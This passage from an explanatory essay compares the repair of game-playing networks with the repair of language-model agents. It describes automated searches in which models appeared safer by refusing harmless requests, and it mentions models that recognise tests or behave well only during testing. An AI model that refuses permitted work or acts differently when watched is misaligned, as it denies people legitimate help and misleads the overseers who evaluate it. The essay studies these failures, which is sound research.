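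Such checks matter because a model can look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In one of the additional experiments, a search that used only the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench, the methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. Two other experiments ran longer searches on larger models and targeted ten kinds of harm at once. Their checks also covered incoherent answers, signs that the model recognised the test, and worse results on any of the ten harms. These checks rejected 73 of 340 versions of a model with 32 billion weights and 90 of 227 versions of a model with 72 billion.

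Training on one benchmark also produced a narrow correction. For hidden instructions, the agents closed 70.9% of the gap on the only benchmark they could see. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and −11.9% on another, meaning the model got worse on the second. KataGo likewise learned to handle the rings in its training but still lost to new ones. Using several benchmarks at once helped, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

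### Judges, transcripts and untested abilities

In a board game, the rules determine who won, and for small games a solver can check every move. Most tasks for language-model agents have no comparable check. Chen and colleagues used another language model to judge many of the conversations, and that model might judge a repair successful when the fault remains. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even without sabotage by the agents, because of systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. People would then trust a correction that had failed. The ten failures avoid some of this problem because they already have public benchmarks, but there are no benchmarks for failures that nobody has thought to measure.

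A language-model agent also keeps part of its plan outside the network, in its written reasoning, notes and tool results. If an engineer corrected the activations at one step, the model could still read the old plan back from the transcript at the next. The faulty rule in the invented Sokoban corridor similarly restored the old plan after someone had edited it by hand.

The transcript can cause errors of its own. When an agent's move fails, the program usually writes the move and an error message into the record and asks again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, measured the effect on small language models in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello with

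$$G=\log \pi(a\mid C)-\log \pi(a\mid C')$$

where $\pi(a\mid C)$ is the probability of the failed move $a$ before the attempt, and $C'$ is the same context with the failure added. A useful record should make $G$ positive. Over eight models with up to 1.7 billion weights, it averaged −1.38 per token, which makes each token of the failed move about four times as probable. Nearly all of this came from having the move's text in the record, and almost none from the error message.

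The effect appeared for illegal moves but not for legal losing ones, and one of the eight models clearly did the opposite. Telling the models not to repeat the move didn't help, but describing the failure without writing out the move removed most of the effect on average. Much larger models may not behave this way. Researchers could easily mistake such an error for a fault in the model's planning, but the better repair here is to change what the program writes in the transcript and leave the network as it is.

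Unintended damage from a repair is also harder to measure in a language model. Everything a chess engine does serves one goal, and a match of 20,000 games samples the positions it meets in ordinary play. A language model translates, writes code and gives medical information, among other things, and nobody has a complete list of its abilities. If a repair ruined one ability in a hundred, testing three abilities chosen at random would have a 3% chance of including the ruined one.

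### What language makes easier

Even so, there is a good case that language models should be easier to repair than chess networks, because their concepts often have names. Lin and colleagues had to write chess rules and check them against positions to find out what Leela's features represent. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) could label a language model's features with tags that users had already attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. If a feature is active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", it probably represents baseball, and one can check by increasing the feature's activation and reading what the model writes.

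In the AxBench benchmark, a language model rates steered text for fluency, following the instruction and including the chosen concept. Steering with well-chosen labelled features performed nearly as well on it as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Earlier results on the same benchmark had been much worse, so poor steering may sometimes result from badly labelled features.

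Language also lets people correct a model without working on its internals directly. They can tell a web agent to use only the listed elements, ask it to check its answer, or have it write better examples for its own training. An internal repair therefore has to meet a higher standard in a language model than in Leela, which can't be asked to consider more sacrifices. On AxBench, even Jørgensen and Hansen's improved steering was still not fully competitive with asking for the concept in the prompt.

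Prompts and ordinary training are less convincing as corrections when a model might behave well only during testing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to look beyond behaviour, but they consider it unclear whether current methods for studying internals can deal with such failures. Aghzal and colleagues' probe, a modest example of what those methods can already do, often detected a mistake before the agent acted. A program could use that warning to make the agent reconsider, even though nobody yet knows how to remove the cause of the mistake.
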